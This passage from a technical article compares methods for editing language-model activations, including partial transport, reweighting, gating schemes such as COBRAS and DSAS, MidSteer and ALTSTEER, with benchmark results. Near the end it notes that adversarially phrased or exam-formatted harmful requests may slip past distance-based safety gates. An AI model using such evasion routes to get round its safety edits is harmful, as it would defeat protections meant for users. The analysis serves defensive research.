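The results on handwritten digits were more mixed. Plain alignment lowered accuracy from 74.3% to 50.0% when the source was MNIST digits and the target was only the digits 0 to 4 from another collection, USPS. Six relaxed versions scored between 71.6% and 81.0%. When the target had only the digits 5 to 9, two of the six did worse than no adaptation. A larger β also weakens the theoretical guarantee, since one term in the error bound can be as large as β times the source error. Wu and colleagues rule out the exchange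 of classes described earlier only under further assumptions, such as that every cluster of target images overlaps with source images of the same class.

An activation edit needs the opposite condition because the later layers should receive edited activations that resemble target activations. The edited source density should therefore be at most 1 + β times the target density. The edit does not have to reproduce every kind of target text, so it can ignore the thank-you notes.

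Relaxing only the target side, as explained earlier, helps with content that is rare in the target but not with missing content. The running example has four cases, with β just large enough for the polite complaints to take whatever the plan sends them, or for the rude complaints to fill them:

| Relaxed constraint | Threats | Source texts that change content |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Half become polite complaints, half thank-yous | 40% |
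| Target only | All become polite complaints | 40% |
| Source only | Half become thank-yous, half stay | 20% |
| Both, with m = 0.6 | All stay | 0% |

Rude complaints become polite complaints in all four cases. If the edit relaxes only the target constraint, it must still move the threats, and polite complaints are the nearest target. If it relaxes only the source constraint, it must still turn some of the source mass into thank-you notes. An edit therefore has to relax the source constraint to leave threats alone, and the target constraint to avoid producing thank-you notes.

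### Reweighting whole classes

Another approach is to give unmatched classes less weight before aligning the domains. Cao and colleagues did this in 2018 with PADA, short for partial adversarial domain adaptation. A classifier trained on the source predicts class probabilities for every target image. PADA averages these predictions over all the target images and divides the averages by the largest one:

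γ = (1/n) Σⱼ ŷⱼ, then γ ← γ/max(γ),

where ŷⱼ is the list of class probabilities for target image j, out of n. Each source image then counts in proportion to its class's weight. In the earlier example with televisions, chairs and mugs, average predictions of 5%, 50% and 45% would give weights of 0.1, 1 and 0.9. Televisions would have only a tenth of the influence of chairs.

PADA applies the weights when training both the classifier and the domain discriminator. On Office-31, it reached 92.7% accuracy, which fell to 90.9% without the weights on the classifier and to 85.4% without those on the discriminator. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping the extra classes out of the alignment. When the target contained all 31 classes, PADA did about as well as plain alignment, so the weights didn't wrongly remove classes.

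Wu and colleagues criticize this kind of reweighting as circular, because the weights are reliable only if the classifier already works on the target. If the classifier mistakes many chairs for televisions, televisions keep a high weight and continue to attract chairs.

PADA also assumes that every target class occurs in the source, which is false in the running example. A classifier trained on complaints and threats has no category for thank-you notes. It might label these notes as threats, since they lie on the same side of the content axis as threats do. Its average prediction would then be 80% complaints and 20% threats, and threats would keep a weight of 0.25 even though the target contains none.

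Even perfect weights on the source can make an edit worse. Suppose the user removes the threats but keeps the thank-you notes. The average content is then 0 in the source and 2 in the target, so the mean shift becomes (2, 3). This shift moves complaints 2 units toward the thank-you notes, compared with 0.4 when the threats were included. If the user also removes the thank-you notes, the shift is (0, 3), which changes only tone. Weighting therefore has to cover both source and target, so the user also needs a way to recognize unmatched content in the target.

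### How well the remedies work on images

The remedies help in image classification. On ImageCLEF, accuracy was 84.1% without adaptation and slightly lower with plain alignment. PADA reached 88.3%, and Chen and colleagues' own method, bi-level unbalanced transport, reached 94.7%.

Chen and colleagues' method computes one unbalanced transport plan between images and another between classes, and uses each plan to help determine the matches in the other. It also uses the masses in the plans to weight the source classes. Accuracy was 91.6% with only the weights, 89.0% with only the transport term, and 94.7% with both. Replacing unbalanced with balanced transport lowered accuracy on all four of their benchmarks, by about 4 points on Office-Home, so relaxing the constraints accounts for part of the method's advantage.

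The method also uses a different cost function. Its plans compare predicted probabilities, and squared distance can make unrelated predictions look alike. For example, if a source image has a 0.7 probability of being in class 3 and a target image has a 0.8 probability of being in class 1, the squared difference is only 0.01. When the classes differ, Chen and colleagues add the two probabilities before squaring, which raises the cost to 2.25. This change also improved accuracy.

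Nguyen and colleagues compare partial and unbalanced transport on Office-Home, once with 65 source classes and 25 target classes and once with all 65 classes in both the source and the target.

| Method | 25 target classes | 65 target classes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 61.4% | 46.1% |
| Balanced transport | 62.1% | 64.6% |
| Unbalanced transport | 76.0% | 70.2% |
| Partial transport | 78.0% | 70.3% |

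When 40 source classes had no counterpart in the target, balanced transport barely helped, while partial transport added almost 17 points. Partial transport was the best method on 11 of the 12 tasks with missing classes, but it beat unbalanced transport by only 2 points, and that lead almost disappeared when the source and target had the same classes. PADA averaged 62.1% on the tasks with missing classes. Its original paper reported a gain of more than 8 points on Office-Home over a baseline of 53.7%, but the gain is less than one point over the later baseline of 61.4%.

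Partial transport beat balanced transport even when the source and target had the same classes, because these methods compute a new plan for each small batch of images, and a batch can lack classes that the full collection contains. Nguyen and colleagues give an example with five source points at heights 1 to 5, each with a target counterpart at the same height. If a batch contains source points 1, 2 and 3 but target points 3, 4 and 5, balanced transport pairs 1 with 3, 2 with 4 and 3 with 5, all of which are wrong. Moving only a third of the mass pairs 3 with 3. A small set of texts used to fit an edit can lack counterparts for the same reason.

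The best fraction to move is therefore an unreliable estimate of how much content the full sets share. Nguyen and colleagues compared accuracy on labeled target images and found that, with the same classes on both sides, the best fraction was between 0.8 and 0.9 for digits, between 0.5 and 0.7 for Office-Home and 0.75 for VisDA. Choosing m this way for an activation edit would require testing whether edited texts keep their content.

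### Weighting the examples that an edit learns from

Weighting has also reached activation edits, as in the influence weights of Dixon and colleagues from October 2026. An example's influence is an estimate of how much extra training on it would strengthen a concept in the model. They measure the concept with sentences that have two endings, one that contains it and one that does not. The estimate favors examples that would strengthen the concept without changing much else. Each example gets a separate score at each layer. If zᵢ is example i's standardized score, its weight is

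wᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

A low temperature T puts almost all the weight on the most influential example, and a high one makes the weights nearly equal. Dixon and colleagues added these weights to Linear-AcT and to LinEAS, the method that trains the maps for all layers together. The table gives some of their results on toxicity, as judged by a language model:

| Model and edit | Toxic | Perplexity on Wikipedia | MMLU |
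|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, LinEAS | 9.5% | 32.4 | 52.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B, weighted LinEAS | 1.8% | 34.6 | 52.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, LinEAS | 10.1% | 25.5 | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weighted LinEAS | 5.2% | 25.1 | 55.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Linear-AcT | 25.7% | 26.1 | 51.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weighted Linear-AcT | 17.7% | 34.7 | 27.6% |

Weighting made LinEAS much more effective with almost no loss of general ability. But with Linear-AcT on Llama, weighting lowered the MMLU score nearly to the 25% expected from guessing. When the aim was to make Llama write about a chosen object, weighting also lowered Linear-AcT's success rate from 25.1% to 2.9%.

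These weights do not solve the problem of missing counterparts. They add up to 1, and the transport between the weighted sets stays balanced, so even a threat with a low weight must move. Influence also measures how strongly an example expresses the behavior, not whether it has a counterpart. Threats might get high weights because they are clearly toxic, even though weights based on counterparts would be zero for them.

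A partial version of the clustered edits of Abdullaev and colleagues and of Makarov could keep the clusters, but it would need to replace both the balanced plan and the rule for new activations.

### Applying a partial plan to new activations

An edit based on a partial plan needs rules for whether to move a new activation and where to move it. The plan does not supply these rules, and the obvious ones can undo its benefit.

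When m = 0.8, half the threats' mass moves to the polite complaints. If the edit sends a new threat to the average destination of the mass that moved, every threat lands at (0, 3) and becomes a complaint. If the average also includes the half that stayed at (4, 0), every threat lands at (2, 1.5), where neither set has any texts. Neither rule reproduces the plan, which leaves half the threats unchanged.

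Routing between clusters can also move activations that the plan left out. At m = 0.6, the complaints have a displacement of (0, 3) and the threats have none. Under the routing rule of Abdullaev and colleagues, with the broad bandwidth calculated earlier, a complaint moves up by 1.89 and a threat by almost as much, 1.71. Only a much narrower bandwidth would leave the threats in place.

Pardini and Papagiannouli define a map that extends a fitted plan to new points. It sends each new point to a weighted average of the target points that received mass, with weights that depend on the new point. Such a map gives every new activation a destination, even if it resembles examples the plan left unmoved. At m = 0.6, only the polite complaints receive mass, so a map of this kind would send every new activation, including threats, to (0, 3). They prove that their map approaches the correct one, but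 they measure the error only over source mass that the plan moves, so the proof doesn't cover the threats.

Partial and unbalanced transport have one-dimensional versions, and Nguyen's introduction to sliced transport has sections on both. But an edit that applies them to each number in an activation separately could move a threat along the tone axis and not the content axis. On the content axis at m = 0.6, the threats stay because they would have to move farthest. On the tone axis, every source text is 3 units from every target text, so distance gives no reason to leave out the threats.

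A simpler use of a partial plan is to select the examples for a mean shift. At m = 0.6, the moved mass has an average displacement of (0, 3). Adding this to every activation makes the complaints polite and moves the threats to (4, 3), where polite threats would lie. The result depends heavily on m. At m = 0.8, the average displacement is (−1, 3), which changes content more than the ordinary mean shift of (0.4, 3) does. The edit also suits only a user who wants threats to become polite. If the aim is harmlessness, it needs a separate rule for threats, such as a gate that detects them while the model runs.

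## Leaving an activation unedited, or choosing its destination

Partial transport determines during fitting which texts' activations stay unchanged. A user can also make this choice while the model runs, using a gate that checks each new activation and weakens or cancels the edit. Alternatively, the user can specify the destination in advance, or write the missing counterparts and refit the edit.

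### Editing only values seen in the source

Linear-AcT has the simplest check. When Rodríguez and colleagues suppress a behavior, they edit a number in an activation only if it lies within the range seen in the source. Their reason is that a map fitted to a few hundred sentences is least accurate at the extremes. They do not use the check when making a model write about a chosen concept.

They compared nine ranges on Gemma-2-2B, from the middle fifth of the source values to no limit. Among the settings that raised perplexity by less than one point, the full observed range removed the most toxicity. Removing the limit raised perplexity further, so the limit protects fluency, but they did not measure its effect on content.

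In the running example, source content runs from 0 to 4. Threats lie at 4, inside the range, so Linear-AcT still moves them to (5, 3). Narrowing the range to the 20th–80th percentiles would not exclude them either, because they make up 40% of the source.

The check does affect an unfamiliar text, such as one at (6, 0). Without the check, the map would raise the text's content from 6 to 7.5. With it, content stays at 6, but tone still rises to 3 because a tone of 0 is familiar. The check therefore leaves individual numbers unedited, not whole texts. If 500 sentences set the range, a new sentence of the same kind falls outside it in about 2/501 of its numbers, or 9 of the 2,304 in a Gemma-2-2B activation. *GAPS* (2026) also works number by number, using a gate to choose which dimensions to edit at each generation step.

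### A support score from both populations

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* introduces COBRAS, a method whose gate uses the target as well as the source. It scales every activation to the same length, so that the distance d between two activations is the angle between them. The gate then takes five steps:

1. Give each pair of an undesired sample j and a desired sample i the weight Qⱼᵢ, proportional to exp(−d²/(2ε)), where ε controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
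2. Find the balanced plan closest to these weights. It has the form Pⱼᵢ = φⱼψᵢQⱼᵢ, with one multiplier for each sample. A standard algorithm finds the multipliers by rescaling rows and columns in turn until every sample has the right mass.
3. For a new activation x, measure its closeness to the undesired samples, φ(x) = Σⱼ φⱼ exp(−d(x, hⱼ)²/(2b)), where hⱼ is sample j and b is a bandwidth. Measure its closeness ψ(x) to the desired samples in the same way. The score is u(x) = −log(φ(x)ψ(x)), so a high score means little support.
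4. Compare u(x) with the scores of a set of reference prompts. Let r(x) be the share of them with a lower score.
5. Multiply the size of the edit by g(x) = min{1, (1 − r(x))/(1 − p)}, where p is a coverage chosen by the user.

With p = 0.7, for example, the 70% of reference prompts with the best support get the full edit. Below that level of support the edit shrinks, and it reaches zero for an activation with less support than every reference prompt. COBRAS computes g once, at the last token of the prompt, and uses that value for the whole reply, so the gate does not change if the reply turns threatening halfway through.

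COBRAS multiplies the two closeness values. If it added them, a threat could get a good score merely by resembling other threats. For a small bandwidth, the paper shows that 2b·u(x) approaches the sum of the squared distances to the nearest undesired sample and the nearest desired sample. Using ordinary distances in the running example, a rude complaint scores 0 + 9 = 9 and a threat scores 0 + 25 = 25. The threat's score is higher because threats have no target text directly above them.

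### What the gates save and what they cost

The main test fits each edit on TruthfulQA and then applies it to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and to MMLU. Neither is about common misconceptions, so the edit should not affect either. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The TruthfulQA column shows the share of answers that are both true and informative. ODESteer moves an activation in many small steps, and SphericalSteer rotates it toward a desired direction.

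| Edit | Gate | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 43.0% | 48.7% | 61.6% |
| Mean shift | None | 61.0% | 15.8% | 59.8% |
| Mean shift | Nearest-neighbor | 58.6% | 48.9% | 61.6% |
| ODESteer | None | 62.5% | 20.4% | 60.4% |
| ODESteer | Nearest-neighbor | 58.2% | 49.5% | 61.6% |
| SphericalSteer | None | 63.5% | 1.0% | 45.5% |
| SphericalSteer | Nearest-neighbor | 61.7% | 47.3% | 61.6% |
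| COBRAS | None | 68.1% | 1.3% | 48.5% |
| COBRAS | Nearest-neighbor | 63.6% | 47.7% | 61.6% |
| COBRAS | Support score, p = 0.8 | 64.8% | 48.6% | 61.6% |

Without a gate, two of the four edits almost destroy the model's ability to solve mathematics problems. The nearest-neighbor gate restores it in every case but lowers TruthfulQA scores by 1.8 to 4.5 points. The support gate lowers COBRAS's score by 3.3 points.

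The nearest-neighbor gate is a simpler device that fits any edit. It measures the distance ρ from the prompt to its 32nd nearest undesired sample and multiplies the edit by

1/(1 + (ρ/ρ₀)²⁰⁰),

where ρ₀ is the 98th percentile of the same distance among the undesired samples themselves. The exponent makes this almost a switch. A prompt 1% closer than ρ₀ gets 88% of the edit, a prompt 1% farther gets 12%, and one 5% farther gets practically none.

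Such a sharp cut-off needs careful placement. When COBRAS used the 99.5th percentile instead of the default 98th, TruthfulQA rose from 65.5% to 69.2%, but GSM8K fell from 47.5% to 11.6%. COBRAS traces the problem to calibration. The distances that set ρ₀ come from questions with answers attached, while the gate acts on prompts without answers. Measured against those distances, the median TruthfulQA prompt lies at the 96th percentile and the median GSM8K prompt at the 99.2nd, which leaves little room between them for a cut-off. On Mistral-7B, TruthfulQA reached only 42.7% at the default, compared with 59.5% at the 99.5th percentile.

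The support gate avoids this mismatch by calibrating on prompts, and it degrades more gradually. As p rises from 0.6 to 0.9 on Llama, TruthfulQA improves from 62.1% to 66.3% and GSM8K declines from 49.7% to 43.6%. The gate's performance still depends on how distance is measured. When both the edit and the gate used straight-line distances instead of angles, GSM8K accuracy was only 15.1% at p = 0.7.

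The gate is less selective with inputs that resemble the fitting data. For Llama at p = 0.7, MMLU prompts received on average 0% of the edit and GSM8K prompts 7%. Prompts from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two collections of ordinary factual questions, received 30% and 50%. The MMLU and GSM8K prompts also contain worked examples, which the TruthfulQA prompts lack, so the gate may be partly detecting this difference in format.

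### What each gate detects

All these tests concern unfamiliar inputs. A threat in the running example is a familiar input that lacks a counterpart, and most gates cannot detect such inputs. The nearest-neighbor gate, for instance, uses only distances to undesired samples. Threats are 40% of those samples, so a new threat has many close neighbors and gets the full edit.

A trained classifier has the same blind spot if its training data cover only the source behavior. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) trains one at each layer to separate source texts from control texts that the edit should not touch. The classifier's probability h sets the strength of the edit for each token, so the new activation is (1 − h)x + hT(x). This gate, called DSAS, reduced toxicity for all nine combinations of three models and three edits, under the same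 limits on lost fluency and MMLU accuracy. On Gemma-2-2B, it lowered toxicity under LinEAS from 6.5% to 2.3%.

But the target texts shape only T, not h. A threat looks like source text, so h is close to 1 and the edit goes ahead. An example from the paper shows that choosing when to edit is different from choosing the destination. The source texts were about bananas and the target texts were refusals. The unedited model writes that a monkey loves eating bananas, but with one gated edit it writes that the monkey loves eating cheese. The gate correctly identified the banana text, but the output was neither a refusal nor the original statement.

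A user who already knows that threats lack a counterpart could move them from the source set to the control set. In the running example, a straight line separates rude complaints from both threats and polite texts, so a classifier could learn to edit only the complaints. This extends the control set beyond the neutral text that Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues intend it for.

Checking the target alone doesn't solve the problem either. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong et al., 2025) pushes each activation as far as it can while keeping it within the target distribution. It describes that distribution by a mean and a covariance, and accepts any point closer to the mean than the 95th percentile of target texts, measuring distance in units of the target's spread. On the running example's content axis, polite complaints are 0.5 standard deviations from the target mean and thank-you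 notes are 2. A threat under the mean shift lands at 4.4, only 0.6 standard deviations from the mean. No target text is near that point, but it counts as inside because the single accepted region covers the gap between the two groups.

If the line of the push misses the region, the formula moves the activation to the point on that line nearest the region. Setting the strength to zero in that case would leave the activation unedited, so the method would edit only when the line meets the region.

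COBRAS has the information it needs to spare threats, but whether it does so depends on the reference prompts. A threat's score of 25 is worse than a complaint's score of 9, so r for a threat equals the share of complaints among the reference prompts. At p = 0.7 this gives:

| Threats among the reference prompts | r for a threat | Share of the edit that a threat gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0% |
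| 10% | 0.9 | 33% |
| 20% | 0.8 | 67% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 100% |

If the reference prompts have the same mixture as the source, threats get the full edit, because a score of 25 falls within the gate's normal range. The gate's average over the reference prompts doesn't reveal this, because by construction it is always about p + (1 − p)/2. That is 85% at p = 0.7, and the paper reports 85.1% for TruthfulQA on both models it tested. To guard against missing counterparts, the user would have to calibrate the gate only on source texts known to have counterparts.

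Even then, the score measures distance, not content. The previous section's complaints in another language, at (−5, 0), score 34. They have a counterpart, but any threshold that permits editing them also permits editing the threats.

| Gate | Compares the activation with | Effect on a threat | Effect on an unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-AcT's range check | Source, one number at a time | Edits it | Edits only the numbers inside the range |
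| Nearest-neighbor gate | Source | Edits it | Leaves it alone |
| DSAS | Source and control set | Edits it | Depends on the classifier |
| In-Distribution Steering | Target | Edits it | Moves it toward the target |
| COBRAS support gate | Source and target | Depends on the reference prompts | Leaves it alone |

### Specifying the change instead of the whole distribution

An edit can also set only part of the destination. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that selects activations on the wrong side of a linear classifier's boundary and moves each one along a single direction until its position along that direction reaches a chosen value, such as the target average. If the direction is the difference of means in the running example, threats go to (4.36, 2.69) and complaints to (0.43, 3.21). Both keep nearly all their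 content, because the method changes nothing at right angles to the direction.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the user name both the concept to replace and its replacement. Let Z be 1 for texts with a concept and 0 for the others, and let p be the share of texts with the concept. The covariance of the activations X with Z equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the average activation with the concept and the average without it. LEACE, an earlier method for erasing concepts, makes this covariance zero, so a linear predictor can no longer detect the concept. Of all the affine maps that do this, LEACE uses the one that moves the activations by the smallest average squared distance.

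Gaintseva and colleagues first adapt this to swapping. Their LEACE-Switch reverses the covariance:

Cov(T(X), Z) = −Cov(X, Z).

It assumes that every text has either the concept or its opposite, and it swaps the two. Suppose we apply it to the running example, with equal numbers of source and target texts and Z marking politeness. Rude texts move by (0.4, 3), as they do under the mean shift, but polite texts move by (−0.4, −3) and become rude, which an edit for politeness should not cause.

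MidSteer removes the symmetry. If Z₁ marks the source concept and Z₂ the target concept, it requires

Cov(T(X), Z₁) = Cov(X, Z₂),

again with the smallest average squared movement. Write s₁ and s₂ for the covariances of X with Z₁ and Z₂, m for the overall mean and Σ for the covariance matrix of X. For one pair of concepts and an invertible Σ, the solution is

T(x) = x + (s₂ − s₁) · [s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − m)] / [s₁ᵀΣ⁻¹s₁].

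The edit moves every activation along the same direction, s₂ − s₁, in proportion to the fraction, which measures how strongly x expresses the source concept. The formula requires s₁ to be nonzero, so the source concept must correlate linearly with the activations at the chosen layer. With several pairs, the source covariances must also be linearly independent. The general version replaces the inverse with a pseudoinverse and requires the covariances to lie in the directions in which the activations vary.

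To see how this affects other texts, suppose threats make up 1% of a large collection, polite complaints, the chosen replacement, are equally common, and a linear rule identifies threats perfectly. Threats move by the full difference between the two averages, (−4, 3). All other texts move by 1/99 of that in the opposite direction, because the formula keeps the overall mean fixed. If polite complaints were instead twice as common as threats, the threats would end up twice as far from the overall mean as the polite complaints are.

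Gaintseva and colleagues compared the methods on SDXL, an image generator, by changing horses to motorcycles. Plain steering here means reflecting the activation along the direction between concept and non-concept. The motorcycle scores measure how well the images match the word "motorcycle". The last column measures how much images of cows differ from the unedited ones (lower is better).

| Method | Motorcycle score, horse prompts | Motorcycle score, motorcycle prompts | Drift of cow images |
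|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 49.1 | 70.7 | – |
| Plain steering | 69.5 | 52.9 | 42.7 |
| LEACE-Switch | 68.8 | 53.3 | 25.2 |
| MidSteer | 68.7 | 70.7 | 23.9 |

All three methods turn horses into motorcycles, but only MidSteer leaves requests for motorcycles intact. This follows directly from the constraints.

The results on harmful behavior are more mixed. When switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7B-chat, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and LEACE-Switch lowered it to 0.346, while plain steering raised it to 0.380. MidSteer also preserved unrelated concepts, whereas plain steering cut their score from 8.46 to 3.11. But the helpfulness score stayed at the unedited model's 0.117, so the model became less toxic without becoming more helpful. When switching violence to peace in SDXL, MidSteer lowered the violence score from 99.6 to 6.0, the best result, but it also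 changed the images most. All these results come from the strongest setting tested. For MidSteer, that is five times the strength at which its constraint holds, so the theory's guarantee of minimal movement doesn't cover its results.

MidSteer avoids the forced change of content because it does not require the edited texts to reproduce the target's mixture. But the user has to choose the replacement, since the data do not determine one. For example, someone chose a motorcycle to replace a horse, though it is not a horse's counterpart in any general sense. The tests checked unrelated content with separate prompts, about cows or legislators, but did not check whether a rider or a meadow in the original horse picture remained after the edit.

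### Supplying the missing counterpart

If polite threats can exist, the most direct remedy is to write them. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) is one of several projects that collect neutral rewrites of toxic sentences. It asks annotators to keep as much of the content as possible and to make each rewrite as fluent as the original. The toxic and neutral sets then have the same mixture of content, as with the paired image captions, provided the user drops any source sentences that annotators could not rewrite.

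In *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024), annotators produced non-toxic versions of 1,103 of 3,521 toxic German sentences (31%) and 1,007 of 2,328 Hindi ones (43%). These shares are only a rough guide to how often a rewrite is possible, because some of the other sentences may have dropped out for reasons unrelated to meaning. The task was limited to vulgar and profane language and excluded deep insults and hate toward people or groups, where removing the toxicity would mean removing the message.

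In such cases the user can supply a replacement with deliberately different content. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) does this for harmful requests. It gives a model the same requests under two instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and the other for a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. The difference between the average activations gives a direction from the first kind of reply to the second. Because the requests are identical, the direction does not contain a difference in topic. *ALTSTEER* removes the part of this direction that overlaps with a separate refusal direction and adds both directions to the activations, with refusal stronger at the start of the reply and the alternative stronger later.

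On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the edit raised the share of replies to harmful requests that offered a safe alternative from 22.4% to 61.1%. However, 18.0% of all alternatives offered were unsafe, up from 8.6%. Because the edited model also offered far more alternatives, the share of all replies with an unsafe one rose from about 2% to 13%. On Qwen2.5-7B, which already explained its refusals, the edit brought no improvement.

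Another approach is to label the texts by content and fit a separate mean shift for each class. In the running example, complaints get the shift (0, 3), and the thank-you notes are left out because no source text is a thank-you note. Fitting by class also reveals that the target texts include no threats, which a single map fitted to all the texts would have hidden. The user can't compute a shift for that class, and has to write polite threats, choose another destination or leave threats unedited.

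Using the labels when the model runs also requires a classifier, and the damage from its mistakes depends on the map. If the classifier mistakes a threat for a complaint, the shift (0, 3) still produces a polite threat at (4, 3). A map that places every complaint at the center of the polite complaints would turn the same threat into a polite complaint. MidSteer's theorem allows several pairs of concepts at once, so a user could in principle combine "rude complaint to polite complaint" with "threat to refusal" in one affine map, but Gaintseva and colleagues tested only one pair at a time.

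### The price of leaving a threat alone

A threat that the edit skips keeps its meaning but remains a threat. If a threat does ten times as much harm as a rude complaint, an edit that skips every threat in the running example makes 60% of the source texts polite but removes only 13% of the harm. The exclusion of hate from the rewriting task suggests that the behaviors without a counterpart may well be the worst ones.

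Whether to preserve the meaning depends on whose text it is. If the model is writing its own reply, replacing a threat with a complaint or a refusal is an improvement, since there is little reason to keep the threat's content. But if the model is summarizing a letter that someone received, turning a threat into a complaint could hide a danger from the reader. In a summary, leaving a rude sentence unedited is much safer than making it polite and changing its meaning.

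Gates also miss some prompts they should edit and edit some they should leave alone. Kwon and colleagues' gate switches the edit on when the prompt's activation points toward refusal on average across all layers. On Llama it caught 76.5% of harmful prompts, and only 4.1% of the prompts that triggered it were harmless. Using only the last layer would have caught 88.8%, but 13.4% of the prompts that triggered the gate would have been harmless. They chose to average across layers because most user requests are harmless. A missed prompt does not always lead to a harmful reply, since the unedited model refused 75% to 96% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark.

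They also found that two earlier gates failed in opposite ways. One triggered the edit on ordinary mathematics questions, and accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.6% to 0.4%. The other left many adversarial harmful prompts unedited. The second failure is a particular concern for distance-based gates, because people who want harmful output can choose how to phrase their requests. COBRAS almost turns off for prompts formatted as an exam with worked examples, so a harmful request in that format might also escape the edit. The COBRAS paper warns that its gate does not guarantee safe behavior.

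When a gate detects an activation without a counterpart, the system could apply a different edit, such as one toward refusal, or pass the text to a person, instead of returning the unedited text. For the letter with the threat, it could leave the sentence as it is and mark it for the reader.
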